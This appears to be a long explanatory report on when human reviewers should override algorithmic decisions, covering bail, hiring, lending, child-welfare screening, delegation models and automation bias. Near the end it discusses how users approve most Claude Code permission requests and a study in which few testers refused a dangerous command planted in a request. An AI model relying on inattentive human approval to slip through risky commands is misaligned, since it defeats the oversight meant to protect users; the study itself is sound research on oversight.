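| Line extended to full release | 100% | 12% |

An algorithm that released exactly these 800 people would therefore have a misconduct rate of 12%, or 96 cases. Judge C also releases 800 of her 1,000 defendants, though not the same 800, and 112 of them (14%) commit misconduct. Her discretion adds 2 percentage points to the misconduct rate, or 16 cases.

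A researcher who used only the low-scoring defendants whom A and B released would estimate the algorithm's rate at about 10.5%, and C would look 3.5 points worse. The researcher would be crediting the algorithm for A and B having kept some of the riskier people in jail.

Suppose that Judge D releases 950 people and 15% of them commit misconduct. If the algorithm's rate would also be 15% when it released 950, then D, unlike C, predicts misconduct as well as the algorithm does, even though D looks worse than C.

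Extending the line is the most doubtful step because it assumes the trend continues beyond the data. But many of the real judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to go far. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

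### What the judges' overrides did

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

On average, the judges' discretion raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. The abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same shares.

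An estimated 69% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than they would have had by releasing people by lottery. A lottery would produce the average rate for all defendants, which the extended line puts at 14.7%, however many people the judge released. The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%.

The averages also suggest that these experienced judges did worse than a lottery. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. For the average over all defendants to be 14.7%, those detained would have had a rate of only about 9% if released. The 9% figure has a wide margin of error, but the judges don't seem to have detained the defendants most likely to commit misconduct.

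Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, saving society $2.8 million. The city could instead release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it has now. Total misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants because more people would be free. The researchers value the extra earnings and benefits at $58 million a year.

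### What set the better judges apart

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them with certainty. Angelova and colleagues instead compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, while the others lowered it by 1.5.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

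To find out what the better judges were doing differently, the researchers trained one model to imitate them and another to imitate the weaker judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed the model of them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Since the models captured only how judges used the algorithm's facts, the difference presumably lies in how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have.

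Most of this information was in the same report that gave the risk score. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. Better judges used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often.

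Weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The better judges also generally gave white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct more similar chances of release. A city deciding whose judgement to learn from therefore wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment here.

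### What the study counts as a mistake

All these results assume that the only purpose of bail is to release most people while preventing missed court dates and new arrests. If a judge releases a fairly risky defendant because her children would otherwise go into care, the method counts the decision as a poor prediction.

The assumption is reasonable in this city, where the law lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, and in every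 group at least 74% of judges did worse.

These checks make it unlikely that the weaker judges were skilfully pursuing some other goal, but they can't show that the legal goal is the right one. The method is also hard to apply to sentencing, where a judge may legitimately weigh several purposes, or to a benefits agency that allows for hardship. Such an agency would first have to include hardship in its measure of a good decision.

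### When people know something useful

The bail judges had little chance to learn anything the report didn't contain. They usually decided before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. People might do better when they have met the person they are judging.

Hiring managers' overrides seem to do harm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use it but let them hire whomever they liked. The data from after testing began cover 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

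Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent weeks of that time in paid training. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red, so the test was informative. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. If these managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, their workers should have stayed longer.

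This design avoids part of the problem with bail, because the number of vacancies largely fixes how many people a manager hires. But the researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. Managers might also have knowingly hired people who would leave sooner because they expected them to be more productive, but where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it.

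*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a lending experiment with a more favourable result. The researchers worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The company's model recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers added a slider that let lenders raise or lower this limit, and gave it to a random half of 428 lenders, who together had close to 500,000 borrowers.

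Because lenders got the slider at random, the two groups should have been alike in skill, values and customers. Comparing their whole portfolios therefore shows what the extra discretion did, without having to determine which individual adjustments were right. Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more.

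The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. With all other borrowers, lenders with more discretion did no better. According to Costello and colleagues, the lenders' personal knowledge helped only where the model had very little information. The experiment was short. It compared more discretion with less, so it doesn't show how the model would perform alone. Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

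Other lending research suggests that human judgement does not always help with difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans, in which an algorithm's decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults than those of human underwriters. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the argument for referring an agency's hardest cases to people on the assumption that they will handle them better.

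Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They studied small-business loans for which an AI model made a recommendation and a loan officer decided. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, such as impressions of the borrower that are hard to enter in a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. So private information can help, but only if the person holding it shares the organisation's goals.

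### How hard private information is to prove

College advisers seem likely to have useful private information, since they meet the same students repeatedly and hear about illness, money and family trouble. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 1,037 new students to standard advising or to an intensive programme, in which software warned of academic risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher among students in the programme than among those who received standard advising.

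The trial shows that the whole programme worked, but not whether the software, the extra meetings or the advisers' judgement was responsible. The advisers also weren't strictly overriding anything, because the software flagged students without prescribing what to do. To isolate the advisers' judgement, Schechtman and colleagues used a test based on swaps.

The researchers paired students who looked almost identical in the university's data and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs. For example, if an adviser had helped one student plan a degree but not the other, the swap reversed this. They then checked whether the real actions matched the students' later results more closely than the swapped ones did. If advisers had acted only on the university's data, and their actions had no effect, swapping should have made no difference.

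Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test, including recommending a schedule and discussing problems with progress towards a degree. The researchers describe these five, which made up 67% of everything the advisers did, as potentially "expertly targeted".

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can never establish expertise by themselves, because two explanations can fit the same data. In one, an adviser spots a struggling student and gives the right help. In the other, the adviser's action has an effect, but it would have had the same effect on any student.

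Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. Advisers may have been identifying students who were already in trouble, or they may have been giving bad advice. Students who were recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term, perhaps because students who plan to return are the ones who ask for one. The advisers' notes describe health problems, money worries and career plans, which supports the explanation that they were identifying students in trouble.

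The pairs also matched students mainly on information from when they enrolled. An adviser who only reacted to last term's bad grades could therefore pass the test, although software could easily use those grades too. When an agency tests whether its reviewers have information the software lacks, it should include all the data the software could have used.

### When the software is wrong

Private information is most valuable when the system has made a mistake that a person can see. A fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe this. Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was in the top three levels, the screen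 labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The county later discovered that the tool had been using some wrong inputs, often by treating a family's history as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

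Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11–15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since after an investigation the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that only the fault had made mandatory, modestly below the 66% for all reports marked as mandatory. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of this. Some of the investigations prompted by the fault were also justified, since a caller can describe something alarming about a family with a low score.

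De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, which showed the history that the tool had misread. A reviewer who sees only the score, or a summary built from the same faulty inputs, cannot notice such an error. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family without a score, while a new recruit might not.

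This study is compatible with the one on bail, because it measures whether people corrected a broken tool back towards its proper scores, while Angelova and colleagues measured whether people improved on a working one. The hotline study is also missing outcomes, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that workers left alone. A person can protect against faults and still make ordinary decisions slightly worse, in which case the agency has to ask how often faults occur and how much harm they do.

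### When people are aiming at something else

The slider experiment also included borrowers whom several lenders were competing for. With these borrowers, lenders who had more discretion took on worse credit risks than lenders who had less. Their overrides were failures if judged only by late payment. But their sales orders also rose by more, which suggests that they knowingly accepted risk to win business. Whether this was good judgement depends on the profit from the sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment doesn't take into account.

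An override can also look successful because it uses more resources. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines how closely an officer should supervise someone released from prison. Using what they describe as random assignment of officers, they found that overriding the score to tighten supervision reduced reoffending, while overriding it to relax supervision had no significant effect.

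This might mean that officers were good at choosing whom to watch, or equally that closer supervision reduces reoffending for almost anyone near the boundary between two levels. Telling these apart would require giving the same amount of extra supervision to people chosen by their scores and checking whether the officers' choices reduced reoffending more. Comparing judges at equal release rates follows the same principle.

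### Measuring an agency's own overrides

An agency can do better than most of these researchers because it can collect the right data from the start. For every case a person reviews, it should store the score, the recommendation, the decision and the reason for any override. The reviewer has to write down the reason when making the decision, before anyone knows the outcome. If reviewers enter reasons as free text, the agency can later sort them into categories to see which kinds of private information tend to be right.

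The log should also record changes to the inputs, because people can alter a recommendation without formally overriding it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services. In Virginia, officers who formally override a recommendation must justify the override to the court in writing, but many also admitted to influencing the score itself. For instance, one item asks whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week, and one officer was happy to count work off the books. These decisions aren't recorded as overrides, so anyone evaluating a log that contains only the final score and the outcome would attribute the officer's judgement to the software.

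Next, the agency needs to learn what would have happened in the cases that people stopped. For benefit claims, experienced staff can recheck a random sample of both paid and refused claims without knowing the first decision. Rechecking can't test a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, so for forecasts the agency needs some randomness in how it handles cases.

| What the agency randomises | What it learns | Where it is unsuitable |
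|---|---|---|
| Which reviewer gets a case | How reviewers differ in skill, after comparison at equal rates | Where cases need a specialist |
| Which reviewers may override | Whether allowing overrides helps overall | Where people have a right to a human decision |
| Approval of a few cases that would otherwise be refused | What happens to people who are normally refused | Where one bad outcome could be grave, as in child protection |

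Assigning cases at random is the least intrusive of these methods and often only means replacing a habitual way of assigning them. Approving a few doubtful loans costs a lender some money. No county could deliberately show its hotline workers false scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the effect of such scores only because a fault had already produced them.

To compare reviewers with the software at equal refusal rates, suppose that the benefits agency randomly divides the 1,500 claims in its 0.30 and 0.70 bands among ten reviewers. Each gets 100 claims that score 0.30 and 50 that score 0.70, and 65 of these 150 claims are expected to be invalid. A lenient reviewer refuses 50 claims and a strict one refuses 80. The software would match the lenient reviewer's rate by refusing every claim that scores 0.70, and the strict reviewer's rate by also refusing 30 randomly chosen claims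 that score 0.30.

| | Claims refused | Invalid claims stopped | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Software at the same rate | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Strict reviewer | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Software at the same rate | 80 | 44 | 36 |

Both reviewers improve on the software, the strict one more than the lenient one. At equal rates, the strict reviewer spares six valid claimants whom the software would have refused, and the lenient reviewer spares three. A manager who looked only at wrongful refusals would still criticise the strict reviewer, because she has 30 and the lenient reviewer has 12. If the agency thinks she refuses too many people, it should tell her how bad it considers each type of error, without trying to change how she judges the evidence.

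One month of such figures is weak evidence. If 24% of the lenient reviewer's refusals are wrong, compared with 30% of the software's, the agency would need to check about 440 of her refusals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 refusals a month, that takes about nine months. The bail judges averaged around 600 cases each, which was still too few to assess most of them individually. An agency should therefore report the spread among reviewers and the uncertainty about each one, especially if it might use the figures to restrict someone's overrides.

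The agency should also report results for each group of claimants. If overrides prevent 30 wrongful refusals a month overall, there could be 40 fewer among people who speak English well and 10 more among people who need an interpreter. The agency can check this by setting the software's refusal rate equal to the reviewers' overall rate and then counting wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals within each group.

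Finally, an agency has to test overrides under the conditions in which reviewers will work. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. If instructions can change how well people override, the agency will need to test again whenever it changes its instructions, its software or the information on the reviewer's screen.

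## Deciding how far overrides may go

An agency has to decide how far reviewers may depart from its software before it knows which of them will do it well. As with the bail judges, some reviewers' overrides help and others do harm. Economists call this the delegation problem. An organisation leaves a decision to someone who has better information but slightly different aims. It can't simply pay that person for good results, so it can only limit the choices available to them.

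The economist Bengt Holmström set out the problem in a 1978 thesis and a 1984 paper. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), he identified when the best limit is a single permitted range and showed that people should get more discretion as their aims get closer to the organisation's.

### Information against bias

Suppose the benefits agency also makes one-off hardship grants, and claimants' needs are spread evenly from £0 to £1,000. The software can't distinguish between claimants' needs, so its best recommendation is £500 for everyone. A caseworker who talks to a claimant learns the exact need but wants to pay *b* more than that. The agency's loss is the square of the error, so an error of £200 is four times as bad as one of £100.

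With amounts in thousands of pounds, the average loss is

- 1/12 if the caseworker has to follow the recommendation
- *b*² if the caseworker can pay any amount
- (*c* − *b*)*b*² + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3 if the caseworker can pay any amount up to a cap, *c*.

In the last formula, the first term comes from claimants who get *b* too much, and the second from those who get exactly *c*. The loss is smallest when *c* = 1 − *b*, and this minimum loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. It is always less than the loss from full freedom, and less than the loss from no freedom as long as the bias is below £500.

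The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the average loss.

| Caseworker's bias | No freedom | Full freedom | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £289 | £100 | £93 (cap of £900) |
| £300 | £289 | £300 | £232 (cap of £700) |
| £500 | £289 | £500 | £289 (cap of £500) |

When the bias is £300, full freedom is slightly worse than none, but a cap of £700 beats both. Claimants who need less than £400 still get £300 too much. Everyone else gets £700, which is right on average because their needs run from £400 to £1,000. The agency gives up the caseworker's knowledge about this second group but no longer overpays every one of them.

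This caseworker never wants to pay less than £300, so with the cap, payments will fall between £300 and £700, within £200 of the recommendation. With a caseworker whose bias is £100, they would fall within £400 of it.

Better software weakens the case for discretion. If a new model could narrow each claimant's need to a span of £400, capped discretion would help only if the caseworker's bias were below £200. The caseworker with a bias of £300 should then have no discretion, even though that bias has not changed.

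### Five ways to limit overrides

A permitted band around the recommendation applies Holmström's idea directly and suits decisions about amounts, such as grants or credit limits. A band can also protect against the software's errors. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, describe a petrol station manager whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. She knows a nearby rival charges $4.80, so she caps her price at $5.00. They find that such a cap usually adds nothing if the software approaches the best decision as it gets more data, but can help if the software ignores competitors, uses the wrong type of model or learns from corrupted data.

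For yes-or-no decisions, the agency can set a quota on overrides. A reviewer allowed ten overrides a month has a reason to save them for the cases she feels most strongly about. But under a quota, a small departure from the recommendation counts the same as a large one, and a careless reviewer gets as many overrides as a careful one.

Requiring a reason for an override adds little work, but the reason must be checkable. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a model in which an organisation can pay to inspect a proposal, and the proposer may misreport its value if inspection is unlikely. An inspector can check a reason such as "payslip dated 3 May shows lower earnings", but not "claimant seemed honest".

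Requiring a second signature blocks some bad overrides but also some good ones. Suppose a second reviewer approves 80% of good overrides and 30% of bad ones. If 60 of a caseworker's 100 overrides are good, 48 good ones and 12 bad ones get through, and the number of good overrides minus bad ones rises from 20 to 36. If 90 of the 100 are good, that difference falls from 80 to 69. With these figures, and if blocking a good override is as bad as allowing a bad one, a second signature is worthwhile only for caseworkers whose overrides are good less than about 78% of the time.

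There is an argument for earned discretion, in which reviewers with a proven record get a wider band for overrides, a larger quota or an exemption from the second signature. The record has to be long, since it can take hundreds of checked decisions to tell a reviewer's skill from luck. Until reviewers have such a record, the agency can set the same limits for everyone, based on the group's results.

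### A target for the average

A firm can also limit a manager's choices as a set without limiting any one of them. In *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2021), the manager may hire anyone she likes, provided that the average test score of her hires meets a target.

In the model, the firm hires a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. It sees each applicant's test score. The manager also interviews the applicants, and has personal likes and dislikes unrelated to their quality. The firm wants the highest average quality, while the manager cares about quality but also wants to hire people she likes. When she picks someone with a low score, the firm can't tell whether she learned in the interview that the applicant was good or just likes them.

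The firm can still calculate how much her enthusiasm is worth on average. If quality, scores, interview impressions and personal likings all follow bell curves, the firm's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

(1 − β) × (quality predicted by the test) + β × (manager's valuation),

where β = η/(η + σ²). Here η measures how much the interviews make her estimates of quality vary among applicants with the same test score, and σ² is the variance of her personal likings. If the two are equal, β is one-half. Better interviewing raises β, and stronger favouritism lowers it.

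For example, suppose β is one-half and two applicants' test scores predict qualities of 60 and 80. If the manager values the applicants at 90 and 80, the firm's estimates are 75 and 80, so it should prefer the second. If she values the first at 110, the firm's estimate for that applicant rises to 85, and it should want her to make the exception. She would hire the first applicant in both cases if she had full freedom, and the second in both if exceptions were banned.

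With the right target, the hiring manager makes an exception for a low scorer only when the firm would want it. She has to offset each low-scoring hire with higher scorers, so she demands more from applicants with low scores. Frankel shows that under the best target, the weakest person she hires at each test score is, on average, as good as the weakest she hires at any other score, so the firm would gain nothing by asking her to swap a few low scorers for high scorers, or the reverse.

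In the 2019 version of the paper, Frankel uses an example chosen partly to make the benefit of the best rule considerable. The firm hires a third of applicants, the interview is more informative than the test, and the manager's liking for applicants varies as much as their quality does. The results below come from putting these figures into the model's formulas, with test scores scaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

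| Rule | Average test score of those hired | Average quality, in standard deviations above the pool |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 72 | 0.49 |
| Full freedom | 58 | 0.49 |
| Minimum average score | 68 | 0.59 |

A firm that compared only a ban on overrides with full freedom to override would find that the two perform almost equally well. The target improves average quality by about a fifth, although a manager with the same information and no favourites would raise it to 0.81.

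Real firms have a limited number of applicants, so Frankel also simulated pools of 12 to 96. The target still achieved a large share of the best possible result, and did better than setting a separate acceptance rate for each band of scores.

When the firm doesn't know how skilled or biased a manager is, a minimum average can still be the best rule under certain conditions. A manager who wants to go below the minimum may be unusually perceptive or unusually biased, and the firm can't tell which. A manager who knows she learns little from interviews will choose an average above the minimum. The firm may be tempted to demand an even higher average from her, but if managers expect this, they will stop choosing averages above the minimum, so the firm does better in the long run by keeping to the rule it announced.

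In the claims pipeline, a target for the average score becomes a risk limit. Suppose a reviewer has to pay 90 out of 150 claims, of which 100 score 0.30 and 50 score 0.70. The software would pay 90 of the claims that score 0.30, and 27 of those would be expected to be invalid. If the agency lets the average score of paid claims rise to 0.34, the expected number of invalid claims can rise by 3.6. Swapping in a claim that scores 0.70 adds 0.4 to that number, so the reviewer can make nine such exceptions. If scores were more finely spread, swapping in a claim that scored 0.35 would add only 0.05, so the reviewer could make 72. A quota of nine exceptions would count both kinds equally, even though the first adds eight times as much risk.

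### When the agency knows very little

When a type of grant is new, the agency may have no idea how many people need £100 and how many need £900. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an organisation knows only the lowest and highest possible need and the caseworker's bias, or at least an upper bound on it. The organisation can't use payments to change the caseworker's behaviour, and it judges a rule by its average squared error at the level of need the rule handles worst.

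Under this test, no fixed list of permitted amounts beats both full freedom and a single fixed amount. If the list lets the caseworker respond to need at all, some claimant will get at least *b* too much. When the bias *b* is £500, full freedom and a fixed grant of £500 both have a worst typical error of £500.

The agency could do better with a lottery that pays £250 with probability one-third and otherwise lets the caseworker choose any amount from £500 to £1,000. The fixed payment reduces overpayments to people who need little, and the range helps people who need a lot. The worst typical error falls to £433.

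The best rule that He and colleagues find lowers the default payment to £408. The caseworker can always pay that amount but can never pay between £408 and £592. The agency sometimes also allows payments within a higher range, with a randomly chosen floor and ceiling.

The gap between the £408 default and the higher range keeps the default in use. For a claimant who needs nothing, the caseworker would like to pay £500, so they would choose an amount between £408 and £592 if one were available, because it would be closer to £500 than the default is. If the higher range starts at £900, the caseworker will leave the default only when they want to pay more than £654, which is halfway between £408 and £900.

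An agency could run this rule as an approval process. It would announce the random floor, let the caseworker keep the default or apply for the higher range, and then approve some applications by lottery. Similarly, a university dean may authorise a standard salary offer but approve a much higher range for an exceptional candidate.

Copying the default and the gap without the lottery would lose the advantage, because no fixed rule beats both full freedom and a fixed amount in the worst case. But a benefits agency could hardly defend the lottery to a family that lost it. The rule also suits an organisation that knows little about the cases it will face. Research cited by He and colleagues finds that if the organisation knows the average case, the best rule is again a single range, sometimes with random limits. If it knows the whole distribution, and the distribution is reasonably regular, a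 fixed range like the one in the grant example is best. After a few months of grants, the agency should know enough to switch to an ordinary band.

### When claimants adapt to the rule

Like the caseworker, claimants, borrowers and defendants have private information. They decide what to tell the agency, and they may all want the same outcome whatever the truth is. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, asks how much information a decision-maker can be sure of getting from such people.

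In the model, an informant sends a message without knowing whether a person or a rule the organisation has committed to will act on it. The person works out what the message reveals and makes the best decision for the organisation. If the rule decides every case, or people do, informants lose nothing by sending messages unrelated to the truth, so the organisation can't be sure of doing better than it would with no information. A suitable mixture of the two can guarantee a better result.

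Iakovlev's simplest example has two types of informant, low and high, who can report "low" or "high". Both types want the highest possible decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. In half the cases, the rule gives 0 for "low" and 1 for "high", and in the other half, a person decides. Informants will use both reports only if both lead to the same decision on average, so the person must offset the rule by giving 1 for "low" and 0 for "high". A sensible person would do that only if every high type reported "low" and every low type reported "high", in which case the person can still tell each informant's type from the report.

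In a health insurance example, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no information. The best mixture guarantees about 0.23, while full commitment to a rule could yield 0.27 if applicants behaved as the insurer hoped. By choosing the mixture, the insurer gives up some of the possible gain for a modest guarantee.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. It doesn't cover the case where everyone sends the same message, which no mixture can prevent. Informants' preferences can't depend on the truth, and the person must interpret reports correctly and share the organisation's aims. The rule must also offset the person's response, which may mean treating a favourable report worse than an unfavourable one. This distortion becomes very small as the rule comes to decide nearly all cases, but a public agency would still find it awkward to explain.

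Iakovlev's result gives a reason to keep some human decisions even when the reviewer is no more accurate than the software, but only if those decisions take effect. If an agency reviews random cases just to look for faults and pays the claims regardless, it learns about its software but gives claimants no new reason to be informative.

### Gaming, hard cases and equal treatment

Reviewers can get around most of these limits. A band does little to constrain them if they can change the data that determine the recommendation, as some pretrial officers in Virginia admitted doing. A manager who must meet a target for the average score can still favour low scorers. In Frankel's illustration, the minimum average is 70, and she can accept more people who score below 50 if she also accepts more high scorers and fewer in between. Hiring someone who scores 45 and someone who scores 95 gives the same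 average as hiring two people who score 70. If the low scorer is merely a friend, an applicant in the middle loses a job because of the friendship.

A reviewer who hopes to earn more discretion can behave well until she gets it. Frankel points out that a firm could infer a manager's skill and bias from the average test score and later performance of her hires, but only if she didn't expect the firm to do so. Frankel proposes setting limits based on results from a group of managers, so that no manager's past choices determine her own discretion.

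The agency can also hide the software's score until the reviewer has given her own assessment. In a version of Frankel's model where the firm knows how informed the manager is, the firm can check whether the manager's assessments vary as much as they should and match the hidden scores as closely as they should. If they don't, the firm chooses at random. This threat gives the manager a reason to be honest.

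Hard cases tend to arrive together, which can exhaust a quota on overrides. If a data fault wrongly flags 40 valid claims in a month and the reviewer can make only ten overrides, she has to leave at least 30 families without money even though she knows the software is wrong. Frankel's target has a similar weakness because it assumes the firm knows how informative the test is. An agency should therefore treat an exhausted quota as a reason to investigate. Meanwhile, the reviewer can refer further overrides to a supervisor, who can lift the limit if there is a fault.

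Quotas and averages can also make the outcome of a claim depend on other people's claims. A reviewer with one override left for the month may have to choose between two families with the same evidence. This is easier to accept in hiring, where applicants are competing for a limited number of jobs. A benefit claim is valid or invalid regardless of who else applies, so using up the allowance should trigger a second opinion, never an automatic refusal. Pooling the allowance across a team would at least stop a family's chances from depending on how many overrides its own reviewer had left.

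Earned discretion creates a different inequality, because two claimants with identical cases may get different decisions if only one has a trusted reviewer. Letting any reviewer pass a case to a trusted colleague reduces the problem.

An agency can check past decisions for unequal treatment by comparing the people a reviewer only just accepted, a test that Frankel traces to the economist Gary Becker. If those from one group turn out better than those from another, the reviewer probably held the first group to a higher standard. The agency needs a way to identify these borderline cases, such as asking reviewers to record how close each decision was. Frankel warns that, under a minimum average, a manager with only a weak bias can fail a similar comparison between high and low test scores. The agency should therefore look more closely at a failed test before taking away anyone's discretion.

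### Mercy and legitimacy

A caseworker may knowingly pay an invalid claim to keep a family from losing its home. The firm in Frankel's model cares only about average quality, so it would treat her compassion as bias. Generosity also counts as bias in the grant example, which is fair only if the agency has accounted for everything that matters.

Suppose the agency thinks its caseworker overpays by £300, but £200 of that covers real hardship that its formula omits. The true bias is then £100, and needs run from £200 to £1,200. The best cap is £1,100, with a typical error of £93. If the agency keeps its cap of £700, the typical error is £214, and most of the harm falls on the people in greatest need. Before narrowing anyone's discretion, an agency should read the reasons reviewers gave for their overrides. If the same hardship keeps appearing, the agency should probably change the formula.

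Some mercy is hard to put in a formula because it responds to circumstances nobody foresaw. The agency could give reviewers a separate allowance for it, so that they don't have to call an invalid claim valid to help someone. It could then judge overrides meant to correct errors by whether they were right, and merciful ones by whether the reasons were good and whether reviewers gave similar help to people in similar trouble. But a fixed allowance can run out too, and the law may require officials to consider an exception regardless of the quota.

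An accuracy target also omits the aim of legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide and does so properly. A claimant may accept a refusal more readily from a reviewer who listened and could have decided otherwise. This is a reason to give reviewers real discretion, even if they rarely use it.

An organisation that cares about public approval won't necessarily make better decisions, though. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) models a college that faces pressure when society dislikes its admissions decisions. The college can reduce this pressure by letting applicants withhold their test scores. An agency under similar pressure might prefer its reviewers not to record risk scores they overrode. It would face less criticism, but nobody could then check whether an override was merciful, mistaken or unfair.

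## Keeping reviewers attentive and free to disagree

A reviewer can have full permission to override the software and still agree with it every time. She may have stopped checking because the software is nearly always right, or she may spot a mistake and let it through because she could lose her job for disagreeing. An agency that wants real discretion therefore has to consider how hard it is for reviewers to stay attentive and what happens to those who disagree, as well as what the rules allow.

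### How attention fades

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to stop checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people missed a system's errors even though they had the information to catch them. In one study it cites, by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Some people instead discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

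Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as the number of requests grows. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, which may mean hundreds of requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, and an attentive user would approve those too.

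A request that reviewers should refuse is a better test of their attention. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But low stakes can't easily explain why testers did worse later, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

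Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives people more to have opinions about, so some rejections are probably a matter of taste. Still, the contrast with smaller requests is a reason to ask people fewer and larger questions. A benefits agency could show a caseworker all the evidence on a claim at once, instead of asking her to confirm each document as the software reads it.

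### Better software, less effort

People may also check less because the software has improved. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and told them which kind they had. The recruiters had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, which he knew from test data, so he could score their answers.

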